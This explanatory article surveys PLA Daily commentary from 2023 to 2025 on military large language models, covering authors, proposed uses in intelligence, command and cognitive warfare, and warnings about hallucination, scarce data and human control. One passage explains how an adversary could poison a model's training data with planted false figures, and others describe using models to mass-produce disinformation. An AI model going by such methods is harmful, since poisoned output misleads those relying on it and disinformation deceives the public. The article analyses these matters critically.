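# PLA Daily commentary on military large language models, 2023–2025

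## The newspaper, its authors and the term "military large model"

PLA Daily (解放军报) is the official newspaper of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. In March 2023, four months after the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, the paper began printing signed articles on large language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and can therefore answer questions and write. Several of the authors taught at military colleges. The authors discussed how such models might help with intelligence work, command and cognitive warfare, meaning efforts to change what an adversary's leaders, troops or public believe and are willing to do. They also explained why commanders could not yet trust the models. The discussion was still going on in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model.

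Foreign analysts read these articles for clues to how the PLA intends to use AI. How much they can learn depends on what kind of newspaper PLA Daily is, who wrote the articles, and what the writers meant by "large model", a Chinese term that covers more than its usual English counterpart.

### The newspaper and its Military Forum page

PLA Daily first appeared on 1 January 1956. It belongs to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces and is chaired by Xi Jinping, and the commission's Political Work Department supervises it. State Media Monitor's *People's Liberation Army Daily* (2026) records that the paper has no independent board, charter of autonomy or outside regulator to shield its editors from the military leadership. Its staff are serving soldiers or civilian employees of the military, and they are promoted through the military's personnel system. The paper calls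 itself the Party's mouthpiece within the armed forces. *Original Source*, a short description by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes its line as close to that of People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper.

PLA Daily's readers are mostly serving members of the PLA and the People's Armed Police, according to the notes to an English translation of Rong and Hu's *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (2025), an article covered here. The general public has had access to the paper since 1987. Much of its circulation is obligatory because the military requires subscriptions down to squad level. According to State Media Monitor, the paper ran more than 2,600 editorials, commentaries and theoretical articles on Xi's thinking and the Party's political and military agenda in 2025, so the pieces on large models are a very small part of its opinion writing.

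Essays on future war have their own page, Military Forum (军事论坛), usually page 7, where officers and scholars argue a wide range of views about how wars will go. A contributor to PLA Daily (2020) set out the dangers of military AI on a page that also bore the rubric "Views in debate". In PLA Daily (2021), under the banner "Study military affairs, study war, study fighting" (a directive of Xi's), another contributor described how the cycle of observation, decision and attack shrank from about three days in the 1991 Gulf War to ten minutes in Iraq in 2003. On 30 March 2023, nine days after the first ChatGPT articles, the page in PLA Daily (2023) carried an essay on "people's war" (the doctrine of mass mobilisation associated with Mao Zedong) whose author held that people rather than things decide wars. Xu Sanfei is named as responsible editor on all of these pages, so the forum had the same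 editor before and after the first ChatGPT articles.

A standing column, "Perspectives on Intelligentized Warfare", covers what the PLA calls intelligentized warfare, in which AI shapes sensing, decisions and weapons. It had published more than 70 instalments by April 2023, so the discussion already had its own terms and concerns when large models became a topic.

Editors check the contents of such a paper against military and Party positions, so a signed article expresses at least a view that they were willing to allow. That is informative in a system with this much control, but the article does not commit any unit to buying or using anything. In *Artificial Eyes*, a study of generative AI (AI that produces text, images, sound, video or code) in Chinese military intelligence for the security company Recorded Future, Haver (2025) cautions that such sources do not necessarily represent official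 policy. In *The People’s Liberation Army’s Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from the American research institute RAND, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) similarly warn that findings in the PLA's academic journals may not match what units do.

Wang and colleagues give the newspaper some weight, calling it a primary means of communication to the PLA at large. They take the reprinting of its AI articles by outlets such as the Xinhua news agency as a sign that the ideas were reaching the wider public. The reprints seem weaker evidence than they suggest, because Chinese state outlets routinely reprint one another. Evidence of adoption has to come from procurement records, patents and reports of actual use.

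### The authors

The best-known contributor is Hu Xiaofeng, a retired major general and professor at the College of Joint Operations of the National Defense University, which trains the PLA's most senior commanders. Hu was chief designer of the PLA's first large computer wargaming system, a program in which officers fight simulated campaigns. He has published more than ten monographs and won several national science and technology awards, and Xi personally signed the order for one of his military citations. By 2020 his audio course on the science of war had more than 33 million plays on the PLA's professional education platform. These details come from the notes to *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, whose translator concludes that Hu's writing on the subject in PLA Daily "is not futurism".

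The translator is partly right. Hu has spent a career getting computers to simulate war and is better informed than most people about what a program can do for a commander. Hu's opinion is likely to be respected for that reason, but it is not thereby a decision of the Central Military Commission. Hu wrote alone in March 2023 and with Rong Ming, who works at the same college, in January 2025.

Mao Weihao, who wrote an April 2023 article on the military uses of ChatGPT, is a more junior figure. *China's military kicks off debate on use of ChatGPT*, Zhang's report that month in Hong Kong's South China Morning Post, identifies Mao as a lecturer at the Army Command College in Nanjing. Liu Kui and Wang Bingbing wrote about large models in operational command in August 2024. Haver names them but does not give their posts.

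People other than teachers and researchers also wrote about AI for PLA Daily. Wang and colleagues found that contributors on the subject between January 2024 and July 2025 included writers from an air defence brigade of the Eastern Theater Command, a heavy combined-arms brigade, the Academy of Military Sciences and the Henan Provincial Military District. Those articles concerned AI in the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it, and may not have dealt with language models.

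### What a military large model is

Chinese writers mostly say "large model" (大模型) where English speakers would say "large language model". *大模型技术及应用*, the preface to a special column in a Chinese data-processing journal, defines a large model as a machine-learning model with roughly ten billion or more parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. This definition is not limited to language models. Haver points out that some large models are not generative, and counted a reference to a large model as generative AI only where other information confirmed it.

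A military large model (军事大模型) is a large model built for military tasks or adapted to them. In *Aiwu Large Model+*, Cui, Gao and colleagues describe a system from the engineering university of the People's Armed Police that combines a language model with a specialised body of text, an understanding of military terms in set tasks, input beyond plain text, and links for passing instructions to crewed and uncrewed platforms. The term also covers non-combat systems such as the military's own "military media large model", which helps PLA Daily's newsroom with production.

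In a survey, Qin, Gu and colleagues (2025) define a language model as a neural network with many parameters, usually billions, that learns from large amounts of unlabelled text. The network starts with arbitrary parameter values. A training program feeds it a passage and has it assign a probability to every possible next word or fragment of a word. The program then computes a penalty, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the true continuation. The penalty is about 0.7 if that probability was one half, and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The program adjusts all the parameters slightly to lower the penalty, then repeats the process on more text an enormous number of times. No one has to label the text by hand, because the correct answer is already in the passage. To write, the finished model picks a likely next fragment, adds it to the text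 so far and repeats the step.

A model's parameters don't change after training ends, so a model whose training text ends in March has no information about a troop movement in May. Someone has to include a report of the movement in the prompt, connect the model to a search tool or database, or train it again. This matters more in an army than in an office because much of what a commander needs to know is only hours old.

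Hallucinations, which are fluent and plausible but false outputs, stem from the same procedure. The penalty measures how well the network predicts text, so it favors true statements only to the extent that they are common in the training text. When a model is asked for the capital of France, the most likely answer is also the correct one. The training text may contain nothing about the call sign of an obscure unit, but the model still produces probabilities, and an invented call sign in the correct format will look likely. Developers can reduce the problem, but not eliminate it, by training a model to admit ignorance more often.

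Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on specialised material. In *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) judged that hallucination made existing models unfit for direct use on military open-source intelligence, which is intelligence from public material. The team, which included researchers from the Academy of Military Sciences, collected about 100,000 dialogue records on military subjects from the internet. They used these to fine-tune LLaMA-13B, a model from the American company Meta, and called the result ChatBIT. On military questions, ChatBIT beat Vicuna-13B, another model of the same size, on every measure. The measures, BLEU and several versions of ROUGE, score how far an answer's wording overlaps with a reference answer, so they do not show how often ChatBIT still made things up. Fine-tuning also does not give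 a model live information, because the model's parameters are fixed once training ends.

A cheaper method is to leave the model's parameters unchanged and put instructions, examples and documents in the prompt. *Review of Military Applications of Foundation Model Technology* (Gao, Shen et al., 2024) covers both fine-tuning and this kind of prompting. The articles of spring 2023 were mostly about ChatGPT, an American general-purpose product, so their claims concern what a model of that type might do for an army rather than a Chinese military system that already existed.

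Earlier military AI did narrower jobs. A contributor to PLA Daily (2021), writing on precision strikes, proposed using image recognition, language processing and data mining to sort reports from many sensors and pick out targets. Such systems classify and match, while a large language model can also write a plan or a summary in response to an order in ordinary language, and the same model can do many different tasks.

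Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a separate concept, meaning AI that can match people across the full range of intellectual work. The Chinese phrase 通用人工智能 can mean either AGI or merely "general-purpose AI". The translator of *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* observes that Rong and Hu write out the Chinese phrase once and then use the English letters "AGI", which suggests the stronger meaning, while Ye Chaoyang's editor's afterword returns to the ambiguous Chinese phrase. Rong and Hu also call large language models a representative form of AGI, so some of their statements about AGI may refer to systems that already exist.

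### The articles and where they appeared

The table lists the articles for which Haver or the translator of Rong and Hu gives a date, an author and a title.

| Date | Author | Title | Subject | Source in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 March 2023 | Hu Xiaofeng | "ChatGPT, How Should We View It?" | What ChatGPT could offer commanders | Summary by Haver |
| 13 April 2023 | Mao Weihao | "The Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence From the Perspective of ChatGPT" | Uses of ChatGPT in peacetime and wartime | Summary by Haver; press report by Zhang |
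| 29 August 2024 | Liu Kui and Wang Bingbing | "Opportunities and Limitations of Large Models in Operational Command and Control" | What large models can and cannot do for a command post | Summary by Haver |
| 21 January 2025 | Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng | "Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI" | Whether AGI would change war, deterrence and military theory | Full translation |

In the South China Morning Post, Zhang mistakenly described Mao's article as the first time China's armed forces had publicly discussed ChatGPT. Hu's article had come out 23 days earlier, and PLA Daily printed a second piece on ChatGPT the same day. The mistake matters a little because it credits Mao, a lecturer in Nanjing, with opening a debate that Hu, one of the PLA's senior wargaming specialists, had already joined.

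The other error is in labelling, as foreign studies sometimes use the heading "PLA media" for articles that PLA Daily did not print. Si Jia's article ran in China Youth Daily, the newspaper of the Communist Youth League, a civilian organisation. Li Jiajun's apparently ran in China National Defense News, which comes from the same military newspaper house as PLA Daily. It is also unclear where the article by Liu and Wang appeared, because Haver attributes it to PLA Daily in one place and to China Military Online, a website of the PLA's wider news organisation, in another.

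The list is surely incomplete. Wang and colleagues counted one or two PLA Daily articles a month on AI and kill chains over 19 months, or 19 to 38 in total, any of which may have discussed large models. The originals exist but take some effort to find. Haver cites archived copies of web pages. A link to the full issue of 21 January 2025 no longer works, although the article itself remained online. East View's *Jiefangjun Bao (PLA Daily) Digital Archive* offers back issues.

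Most English-language readers therefore depend on summaries written by people with particular interests. Haver chose articles that bear on intelligence and summarised the parts about intelligence, so the summaries could easily omit a warning about command or ideology in the same article. The one full translation in the table avoids that problem, though its translator used AI assistance and corrected the result by hand.

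## What the authors expected models to do for intelligence, command and cognitive warfare

Between 21 March and 18 April 2023, PLA Daily printed at least five signed articles proposing uses for ChatGPT-style models. Mao Weihao wrote mainly about intelligence, and Shen Bilong about cognitive warfare. Hu Xiaofeng, Hu Yushan, and the joint authors Zhang Guangsheng and Tian Ling focused more on command. In each proposed use, the model takes an input and produces an output that a person acts on. Each claimed benefit depends on a premise, and some of the premises are much easier to believe than others.

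### Intelligence

Mao's article of 13 April discusses peacetime and wartime uses separately. In peacetime, according to Haver's summary, ChatGPT would serve analysts as a virtual assistant. It would process more public internet material than any staff could read and find hidden items of high value. An analyst would then decide what to do with them.

This works only if the model can recognise what is valuable. A language model can reasonably be asked to find every mention of a certain ship in a large pile of posts. But whether a mention matters often depends on things only the analyst knows, some of them secret, and somebody has to put that knowledge into the prompt. The model also saves less labour than it first appears to. If it reduces 100,000 posts to 200 and an analyst spends three minutes checking each one, the checking takes ten hours. The analyst also has to read a sample of the 99,800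 rejected posts to learn whether the model missed useful ones.

Researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences made narrower proposals in an academic journal in November 2023. According to Haver, they thought generative AI could introduce analysts to unfamiliar technical fields and suggest alternative scenarios and assumptions to counter their biases. These uses are easier to defend than Mao's, because the analyst can judge everything the model produces and loses only a few minutes on a silly scenario. Under Mao's proposal, nobody would notice if the model wrongly discarded a report.

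Mao expected that in wartime ChatGPT would automatically merge large amounts of battlefield intelligence into one comprehensive report on the situation. Intelligence staff would have less to do, and combat personnel would analyse and plan better. This assumes that reports reach the model promptly in a form it can read, and that the merged text preserves any disagreements between the original reports.

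The PLA wanted to merge intelligence sources before ChatGPT existed. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC's Adaptation of Open Source LLM for Military and Security Purposes* describes a PLA effort to combine satellite feeds, cyber intelligence and intercepted communications. This aim fits the joint operations outline that the PLA has had on trial since 2020. A language model can also read reports in ordinary prose and write up the result. In December 2024, a state-owned defence research institute applied for a patent on a military language model, close to Mao's idea, with further training on public, human, signals, geospatial and technical intelligence. Haver lists it as a proposal, and a patent application doesn't prove that the model has been built.

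### Command

According to Haver's summary of an article dated 21 March, Hu Xiaofeng predicted that combatants in future wars would have strong means of collecting intelligence and would perceive events in nearly real time. ChatGPT could then do fairly basic work, such as data analysis and language processing, but Hu expected it to bring a qualitative improvement in commanders' decisions by processing battlefield information in bulk.

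Basic work could have the large effect Hu claims if commanders go wrong chiefly because they have more information than they can digest. But when the enemy has hidden or faked the things that matter, digesting information faster only leads commanders to the same mistake sooner. Both happen in war, so Hu's claim is probably right about some decisions and wrong about others.

Hu Yushan, whose article appeared on the same day, also wrote about support for commanders and expected models to go as far as drafting plans of action. A model would draft a plan from the situation and the commander's wishes, and staff officers would correct it. This helps only if checking a draft is quicker than writing one. A plan for moving a brigade contains dozens of facts, such as how much weight a bridge will bear or who else is using the road at six o'clock, and an error in any one of them can wreck the plan.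 Officers who check every fact may not save much time, while those who skip some are relying on the model to have got them right.

On 18 April, Zhang Guangsheng and Tian Ling proposed that units should make more decisions independently. The model's output would go to the leader of a unit in the field instead of to a headquarters. Units could then decide faster and carry on when their link to headquarters fails. But two companies might each receive a sensible plan that relies on the same artillery battery. Headquarters exist partly to prevent such clashes. A model on each unit's own computer could prevent them only if the units shared data, which they cannot do when the link is broken.

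Takagi (2025) reports in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* that other contributors to the newspaper in 2023 imagined AI taking over command in stages. At first, officers would train a language model on accounts of past wars, and a commander preparing for battle could ask it about similar cases. Later, the model would turn the commander's guidance into reconnaissance plans, fire plans and whole operational plans. Eventually, AI would dominate decisions from planning through combat.

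The evidence for expecting that last stage was thin. One argument was that AI had outscored more than 90 per cent of candidates in the US bar exam and 99 per cent in the USA Biology Olympiad, so it had a good chance of surpassing most commanders. But exams have settled answers and no opponent who adapts to defeat the candidate. Another argument relied on AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself and then beat AlphaGo, which had learned from human games. Go has fixed rules and an undisputed winner, and both players see the whole board, so a program can play millions of games and score every one correctly. A program could train the same way on a military wargame, but it would learn to win by the wargame's rules, even where those rules misrepresent war.

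### Cognitive warfare

The PLA had a concept for this work well before ChatGPT. Beauchamp-Mustafaga (2024), a RAND researcher, testified that the PLA has increasingly organised its online influence efforts around "cognitive domain operations" since the late 2010s. The concept is part of a view that war takes place in physical, information and cognitive domains, where the cognitive domain covers what people think and feel.

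Shen Bilong's article of 11 April 2023 was about mass-producing false news, pictures and video for political effect. An operator gives the model a theme and an audience, then releases the material it produces to the public. The last step depends on how members of the public act, and nobody in the PLA commands them. Takagi found that PLA Daily authors hoped to shift people's values, sway public opinion and control behaviour. They compared the method to targeted advertising in Western countries, in which companies use browsing and shopping records to match advertisements to customers, and compared information to ammunition that has to suit its target. A language model would help by analysing public opinion and then writing disinformation based on the analysis.

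The premise is that cheaper and faster production makes cognitive warfare more effective. Two Chinese academics, Jia Zifang and Wang Dong, defend it in *生成式人工智能对国际安全的影响* (2025), a journal article on generative AI and international security. They argue that the tools help by generating large volumes of material quickly. They add that messages can now evolve faster than human writers could manage, and that the result is long-term pollution of the information people rely on. They say various international actors benefit, so the gain would not be China's alone.

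The premise seems only half right, because an influence campaign needs more than text. It also needs accounts that platforms do not delete and readers who pay attention and believe what they read. If platforms are already removing most of a campaign's accounts, sending a hundred times as many messages may mostly lead to more removals. Tailoring messages to small groups seems more likely to have an effect than sending more of them. Even then, the number of messages sent does not measure how many people changed their minds.

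Cognitive warfare was the most practical of the three uses in 2023. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How China's PLA Could Use Tech Like ChatGPT*, Josh Baughman, an analyst who studied PLA writing on generative AI for a US Air Force institute, thought the PLA could already mass-produce false content. Propagandists need no secret data or link to sensors, and hallucination, a serious problem for intelligence and command, hardly matters when the content is meant to be false.

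Mao's article also discussed cognitive warfare, and English-language accounts emphasize different parts of what it said. According to Zhang's press report, Mao suggested ChatGPT as a tool for planning cognitive warfare. ChinaTalk's *The PLA on Generative AI*, a commentary with translated passages, reads the same article as clearly implying that the United States will use its lead in language models to wage cognitive warfare on others. The two accounts are compatible, but readers should be careful about treating every such passage as a Chinese plan, because some describe what the author fears from the other side.

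### Training, logistics and a list of seven uses

Some authors proposed less dramatic uses. Those in Takagi's survey include a model that would take in records of past training, pass lessons between units and write new exercises and scenarios. This seems one of the sounder proposals, because an instructor can read a scenario before anyone acts on it and an implausible detail does little harm. For logistics, a model would use data on stocks, actual consumption, delivery routes and available transport to forecast demand and plan deliveries. Most of that is arithmetic on tables of numbers, so a language model may not be the right tool.

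Baughman's *China's ChatGPT War*, published by the China Aerospace Studies Institute on 21 August 2023, grouped the proposals in Chinese military writing into seven areas: human-machine interaction, decision-making, network warfare, cognitive warfare, logistics, space operations and training. The next day, The Washington Times (2023) presented these proposals as weapons programmes, saying the institute had assessed that the PLA "is building" AI systems in seven main areas.

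### From conflicting reports to three options

A hypothetical case shows how much the proposals for intelligence and command leave unspecified. A brigade commander wants to know whether an enemy battalion has crossed a river. A drone operator and a scout both report that it has, and an intercepted radio message places it on the far bank. Suppose there was a 50% chance that it had crossed before any reports came in, and each source is right 80% of the time.

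A source that is right four times in five is four times as likely to report a crossing when there was one as when there wasn't. Each independent report of a crossing therefore multiplies the odds by four. After the drone operator's report the odds are 4 to 1, or 80 per cent. After the scout's they are 16 to 1, or about 94 per cent. The intercept indicates that there was no crossing, so it divides the odds by four and brings them back to 80 per cent. But if the scout was only repeating what the drone operator had said over the radio, the two reports count as one, the intercept cancels it, and the chance is 50 per cent. The three reports could be worded identically in both cases, so a model can't tell the cases apart unless someone recorded where the scout's information came from.

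The table follows the case through to a decision and marks which steps the authors described.

| Step | What has to happen | Described or assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | The reports reach the model in readable form, with times and sources | Assumed |
| Match | The model or an officer works out which reports concern the same battalion and which repeat one another | Assumed |
| Weigh | Someone estimates how far to trust each source | Assumed |
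| Brief | The model merges the reports into one account | Described by Mao |
| Draft | The model writes three options: strike the crossing, fall back to a better line, or wait an hour and send another drone | Drafting described by Hu Yushan; the three options are invented |
| Compare | The model predicts how likely each option is to succeed | Described in articles that Takagi surveyed; accuracy assumed |
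| Decide | The commander chooses and gives the orders | Support for the commander described by Hu Xiaofeng; time to check the work assumed |

The authors described the steps in which a model writes text, but mostly took for granted the steps that determine whether the text is true. This affects the choice between the options. If the battalion is 80 per cent likely to have crossed, the commander might reasonably strike the crossing, but at 50 per cent it is probably better to wait for the drone. If the briefing just states that the battalion has crossed, all three options start from the same possible error, and comparing them will not expose it.

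The predicted chances of success are also hard to check. A forecast of 70 per cent is trustworthy if about seven in ten of the plans given that forecast succeed, but no army fights enough similar battles to find out. Exercises can partly substitute for battles if the opposing side is free to do something unexpected.

*“中军帐”静下来了* (“The Commander's Tent Has Gone Quiet”, 2026), a later PLA Daily report by Zhu Baiyan, describes a unit working on the early steps by other means. Zhu visited a command post where engineers had connected separate data sources to a single screen. One commander recalled a mountain exercise some years earlier in which hidden fire pinned down an assault team. By the time the staff had gathered the weather, the available fire support and the positions of neighbouring units, the opportunity had passed. The new system selects information according to each commander's post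 and the phase of the operation. In a simulated exercise, it detected that an enemy firing position had moved and alerted the relevant desks. Zhu calls the cycle from detection to strike noticeably shorter but gives no figure for the time saved, and does not mention a language model.

### The evidence behind the claims

The English summaries and translated passages of the five articles describe no trials or measurements and name no military system. The claims were based on what ChatGPT had done for civilians. One of the Chinese originals may include a test that English-language writers didn't mention, but that seems unlikely, since a test result would have been the most newsworthy part of the article.

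Some other Chinese publications gave more evidence than the PLA Daily articles. The team behind ChatBIT reported scores against a rival model in a 2024 journal article, and Cui and colleagues tried their "Aiwu" command system on worked cases. Those tests have limits, but the researchers showed what they measured. Without such evidence, the PLA Daily articles are not proof that the models worked. They also reveal little about what the PLA was testing in private, because an officer who had run a classified trial could hardly describe it in a newspaper.

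Liu reports in *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military* that PLA Daily, in a 2026 commentary, described the US-Israeli campaign against Iran as the first time AI had been part of the entire cycle of operations.

### Takagi's survey and the question of overestimation

To learn whether the PLA expects too much of AI, Koichiro Takagi, a colonel in Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force, reviewed all of the roughly 370 articles on military theory that PLA Daily published in 2023. He found that 132 of them referred to intelligentization or the military use of AI. Decision-making was the most common application, with 40 articles, followed by unmanned weapons with 27 and cognitive domain operations with 14. Ten covered situational awareness, which involves sifting and merging the information that commanders use to make decisions.

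The survey covers AI in general, and Takagi does not count articles on ChatGPT separately. Much of the material on unmanned weapons concerns drones, robots and swarms and has little to do with language models. The figures show the newspaper's interest in AI during the year when ChatGPT became a topic, but not how much of that interest was due to ChatGPT.

Takagi argues that the PLA is well aware of AI's dangers and limits, and that its reforms may rest on an overestimate of AI, but goes ahead because it expects AI to bring new forms of warfare. One author, citing ChatGPT, argued that enough data and a large enough network may produce abilities that smaller systems lack, so readers should not judge AI by what it could do at the time. Another wrote that "first-class armies design war, second-class armies respond to war." A third recalled that nobody solved the problem of horse manure on London's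 streets in the early twentieth century, but it disappeared when cars arrived, and suggested that the problems of conventional war might disappear in the same way.

The argument about scale has held up well as a forecast of general ability, as models have improved enormously since 2023. The manure story is a much weaker argument. It shows that a new technology can make an old problem irrelevant, but it gives no reason to think this will happen with deception or missing information, and an enemy with AI will presumably use it to deceive.

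Takagi offers a historical precedent for each outcome. In the 1920s the Italian theorist Giulio Douhet argued that bombing alone could break an enemy's will, but no country in the Second World War surrendered because of strategic bombing alone. Germany developed its theory of armoured warfare in the same decade, when tanks were still primitive, and used it to defeat a French army that had more and better tanks. The precedents show that early enthusiasm for a weapon can prove right or wrong, but they don't help to determine which is true of military language models.

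It is also hard to treat 132 articles as the view of one institution. Some authors warned that AI could not replace commanders, while others expected it to surpass them. Takagi takes the two positions together to mean that the PLA knows the risks and accepts them. But the articles would look much the same if cautious and enthusiastic officers disagreed and the PLA had not yet decided which of them was right.

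## What the authors warned of: unreliable answers, loss of human command and ideological risk

Articles often combined enthusiasm with caution. Mao Weihao, who wanted analysts to use ChatGPT as an assistant, also discussed AI's general weaknesses. According to Zhang's report in the South China Morning Post, Mao thought human innovation could give soldiers an edge over AI. Other contributors wrote mainly about the risks.

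Such doubts are older than ChatGPT. *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a 2024 study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, drew on 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 in which defence experts described obstacles to military AI. Large models added a new problem because they answer questions in confident prose whether or not the answers are well founded.

### Scarce data and costly computing

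Shen Zhengzheng and Shu Zhe wrote on 14 April 2023, the day after Mao's article, that scarce combat data, poor labelling and the cost of computing were practical obstacles. English-language readers know their argument, and those of Zeng Zilin and of Jia Lili and Yue Fan below, through Baughman's summaries in *China's ChatGPT War*.

The PLA last fought a major war in 1979, against Vietnam. Exercises produce plenty of records, but those records only show how an opposing side behaved under the exercise's rules. Baughman told Air & Space Forces Magazine that American developers also struggle to build accurate military data sets, though the problem may be worse for the PLA because it lacks combat experience.

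The complaint about labelling concerns a later stage of training, when developers teach the model what a good answer to a military question looks like, because a language model needs no labels to learn to predict text. Someone has to label an exercise record with what the commander knew at the time and whether the decision was sound or just lucky, and two competent officers may disagree. Baughman also found complaints in Chinese military media that too few professional users were working with such systems.

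Secrecy makes the shortage worse. In the November 2023 journal article that Haver summarises, researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences pointed to the difficulty of training models on state secrets and sensitive intelligence. The most useful records are often secret, and a model trained on them may reveal them to a user without clearance. If developers leave them out, the model will have little information about the enemy beyond what is public.

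A model's computing needs are easier to reduce. A model with 13 billion parameters takes up 26 gigabytes of memory when each parameter is stored in 16 bits, but 6.5 gigabytes when each is stored in four, so it fits on a much smaller computer. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) describes Chinese researchers' interest in this kind of compression, which usually reduces performance slightly, and in small models for front-line units. American export controls on chips also encourage these approaches. But reducing computing needs does not make up for the lack of records from a war that the PLA has not fought.

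### Answers that a commander cannot check

Shen and Shu also objected that large models are black boxes and that they state falsehoods as fact. Either fault can occur without the other. A large model has billions of parameters, and no engineer can identify the ones that made it place a battalion on the far bank of a river. An officer can ask the model for its reasons, but the reply is also generated text and may not describe how the model reached its answer.

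Opacity alone seems a weak objection. Commanders trust staff officers whose thinking they can't inspect, and radar whose circuits few of them could explain, because both have a track record. A military language model doesn't have one yet. A model that failed in one exercise out of ten would still get through 20 exercises without a serious error about 12 per cent of the time. To be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below one in a hundred, testers would need about 300 trials without a failure, and the trials would have to resemble war. The shortage of combat data therefore also limits the evidence about whether a model works.

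Researchers writing in academic journals described the danger in stronger terms than most newspaper contributors. In *类ChatGPT赋能指挥控制的情报提升和情报局限*, Sun Yazhou and colleagues (2024) traced information through the command cycle, from forming a picture of the battlefield to making a decision. They concluded that ChatGPT-like tools could greatly improve intelligence at both stages, but that the tools' limits could also have catastrophic consequences. A false report that enters the picture early becomes a premise of every later decision.

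Liu Kui and Wang Bingbing were more specific in August 2024. By Haver's account, they thought large models could write intelligence briefs, extract the main points from reports and predict changes on the battlefield. But they argued that the models cannot replace up-to-date intelligence because, like encyclopedias, they can look up only what was in their training data. The comparison is too strict, since a model can also use a fresh report that someone gives it. Their conclusion still holds, because the model would be only as current and truthful as the reports it was given.

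An enemy will try to corrupt both the reports and the training data. Zeng Zilin wrote on 23 May 2023 about poisoned data, meaning false or slanted material that an adversary plants where a developer will collect it. The adversary might publish several hundred pages that misstate a radar's range. The model learns the wrong figure as it learns correct ones, and testers won't notice unless they ask about that radar. A large dataset gives limited protection, because 500 planted records in a set of 100,000 make up only half a per cent of it but may be all it contains on the subject.

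PLA Daily warned of forged evidence well before ChatGPT. On 19 June 2020, Yang Baosheng wrote about the danger of deepfakes, which are AI-made images, sound or video of things that never happened. In Haver's summary, Yang feared that competing countries' intelligence agencies could use them to interfere with rival agencies and limit the scope of their operations. The Academy of Military Sciences researchers later warned of fake technical documents too. In September 2024, researchers at the National University of Defense Technology argued that deepfakes make it much harder to exploit the mass of material on the internet. This is a serious problem for Mao's proposal to use ChatGPT to find hidden intelligence on the public internet, where anyone can publish.

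Wang Wenbo, a columnist for the PLA's social media brand Jun Zhengping, warned of American deepfakes on 14 April 2023 and wrote, incorrectly, that Reuters had released thirty deepfakes during the India–Pakistan crisis of 2019. Reuters had identified and reported on them, as Irene Zhang (2023) points out in *The PLA on Generative AI + NYC Meetup!*, a set of translations for ChinaTalk. Zhang suspects that Wang changed the wording on purpose, because other Chinese outlets had it right. It could also be a slip, since the Chinese words for "discovered" (发现) and "released" (发布) differ by one character. In either case, a model trained on Chinese military publications would learn the false claim.

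The concern was still present in November 2026, when a contributor to PLA Daily argued that AI has embedded uncertainty in every link of the command chain, in a less visible form, rather than removing it.

### Specialised training as a remedy

One response to hallucination is to train a model further on military material. Haver judges that the PLA and China's defence industry are probably prioritising such models because they have recognised the limits of general-purpose ones. ChatBIT, the adaptation of Meta's LLaMA-13B, is the best-documented attempt.

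Fine-tuning can be affordable for a small team. Cheung describes a method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, that Chinese researchers use to customise Llama. Much of a model consists of large grids of numbers. The developer leaves a grid W unchanged, trains two thin grids B and A, and uses W + BA in place of W. If W has 5,120 rows and columns, it holds about 26 million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, together they hold 81,920, or 0.3 per cent as many.

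Zhang Huaping and colleagues reported how far ChatBIT outscored Vicuna-13B on each of four measures.

| Measure | What it rewards | ChatBIT's lead over Vicuna-13B |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Short runs of words that also occur in a reference answer | 2.39 |
| ROUGE-1 | Single words shared with the reference | 3.21 |
| ROUGE-2 | Pairs of adjacent words shared with the reference | 2.26 |
| ROUGE-L | The longest series of shared words in the same order | 1.59 |

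The team concluded that ChatBIT gives more accurate and reliable information, but ROUGE scores measure shared wording, which is a poor guide to truth. If the reference answer is "The battalion crossed the river at dawn", the false answer "The battalion crossed the river at dusk" shares six of its seven words and scores 86 per cent on ROUGE-1. "At first light the unit got over the water" is correct but shares only "at" and two uses of "the", so it scores 38 per cent. On ROUGE-2 the false answer scores 83 per cent and the correct one zero.

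Overlap has some value as a measure, since an answer that shares no words with a good reference is often bad. But fine-tuning teaches a model the vocabulary and style of its new material, and that alone can raise the score. Vicuna was also a weak baseline, as its developers had not prepared it for Chinese military questions. To learn whether ChatBIT hallucinates less, the team would have needed specialists to check each factual statement and count the false ones.

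The published examples are more persuasive than the scores. Cheung recounts that when asked about the United States Army Research Laboratory, ChatBIT correctly described its work on AI, cybersecurity and drones, while Vicuna gave a wrong answer. ChatBIT also explained a Chinese measure of how much a weapon adds to combat power, while Vicuna's answer was superficial. These examples suggest that the extra training filled some gaps in the model's knowledge. However, the developers chose them, and both questions have answers that stay the same for years, unlike a question about where an enemy battalion is now.

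### Why a person should command

Jia Lili and Yue Fan warned on 7 April 2023 of technology that escapes control, a worry that better answers would not remove. Hu Xiaofeng had ended the article of 21 March with a similar warning about keeping AI under human control. Haver's summary of that article covers only the benefits, so a reader who relied on it might think Hu had no reservations.

A contributor to PLA Daily made the argument at greater length on 31 December 2024. The Star's *China’s military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield*, a reprinted South China Morning Post report, summarizes it with translated quotations. The contributor held that AI cannot replace commanders because it lacks self-awareness. Human commanders respond to events and exploit an enemy's weaknesses, while AI works within limits preset by its algorithms and often lacks originality. AI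 also cannot reflect on its actions or take responsibility for them. The contributor concluded that people should make the final decisions, partly to guard against errors from AI's "black-box nature".

The premise about self-awareness adds very little to the argument. No sensible army would give command to a fully self-aware model that put one battalion in five on the wrong bank of a river. If a model with no inner life had been right in thousands of realistic trials, its lack of self-awareness would not make its next order any worse. A more useful version of the premise is that a model may not detect when it is likely to be wrong. Testers can measure that by comparing the model's stated confidence with its results, but the objection is then to unreliability rather than to a lack of self-awareness.

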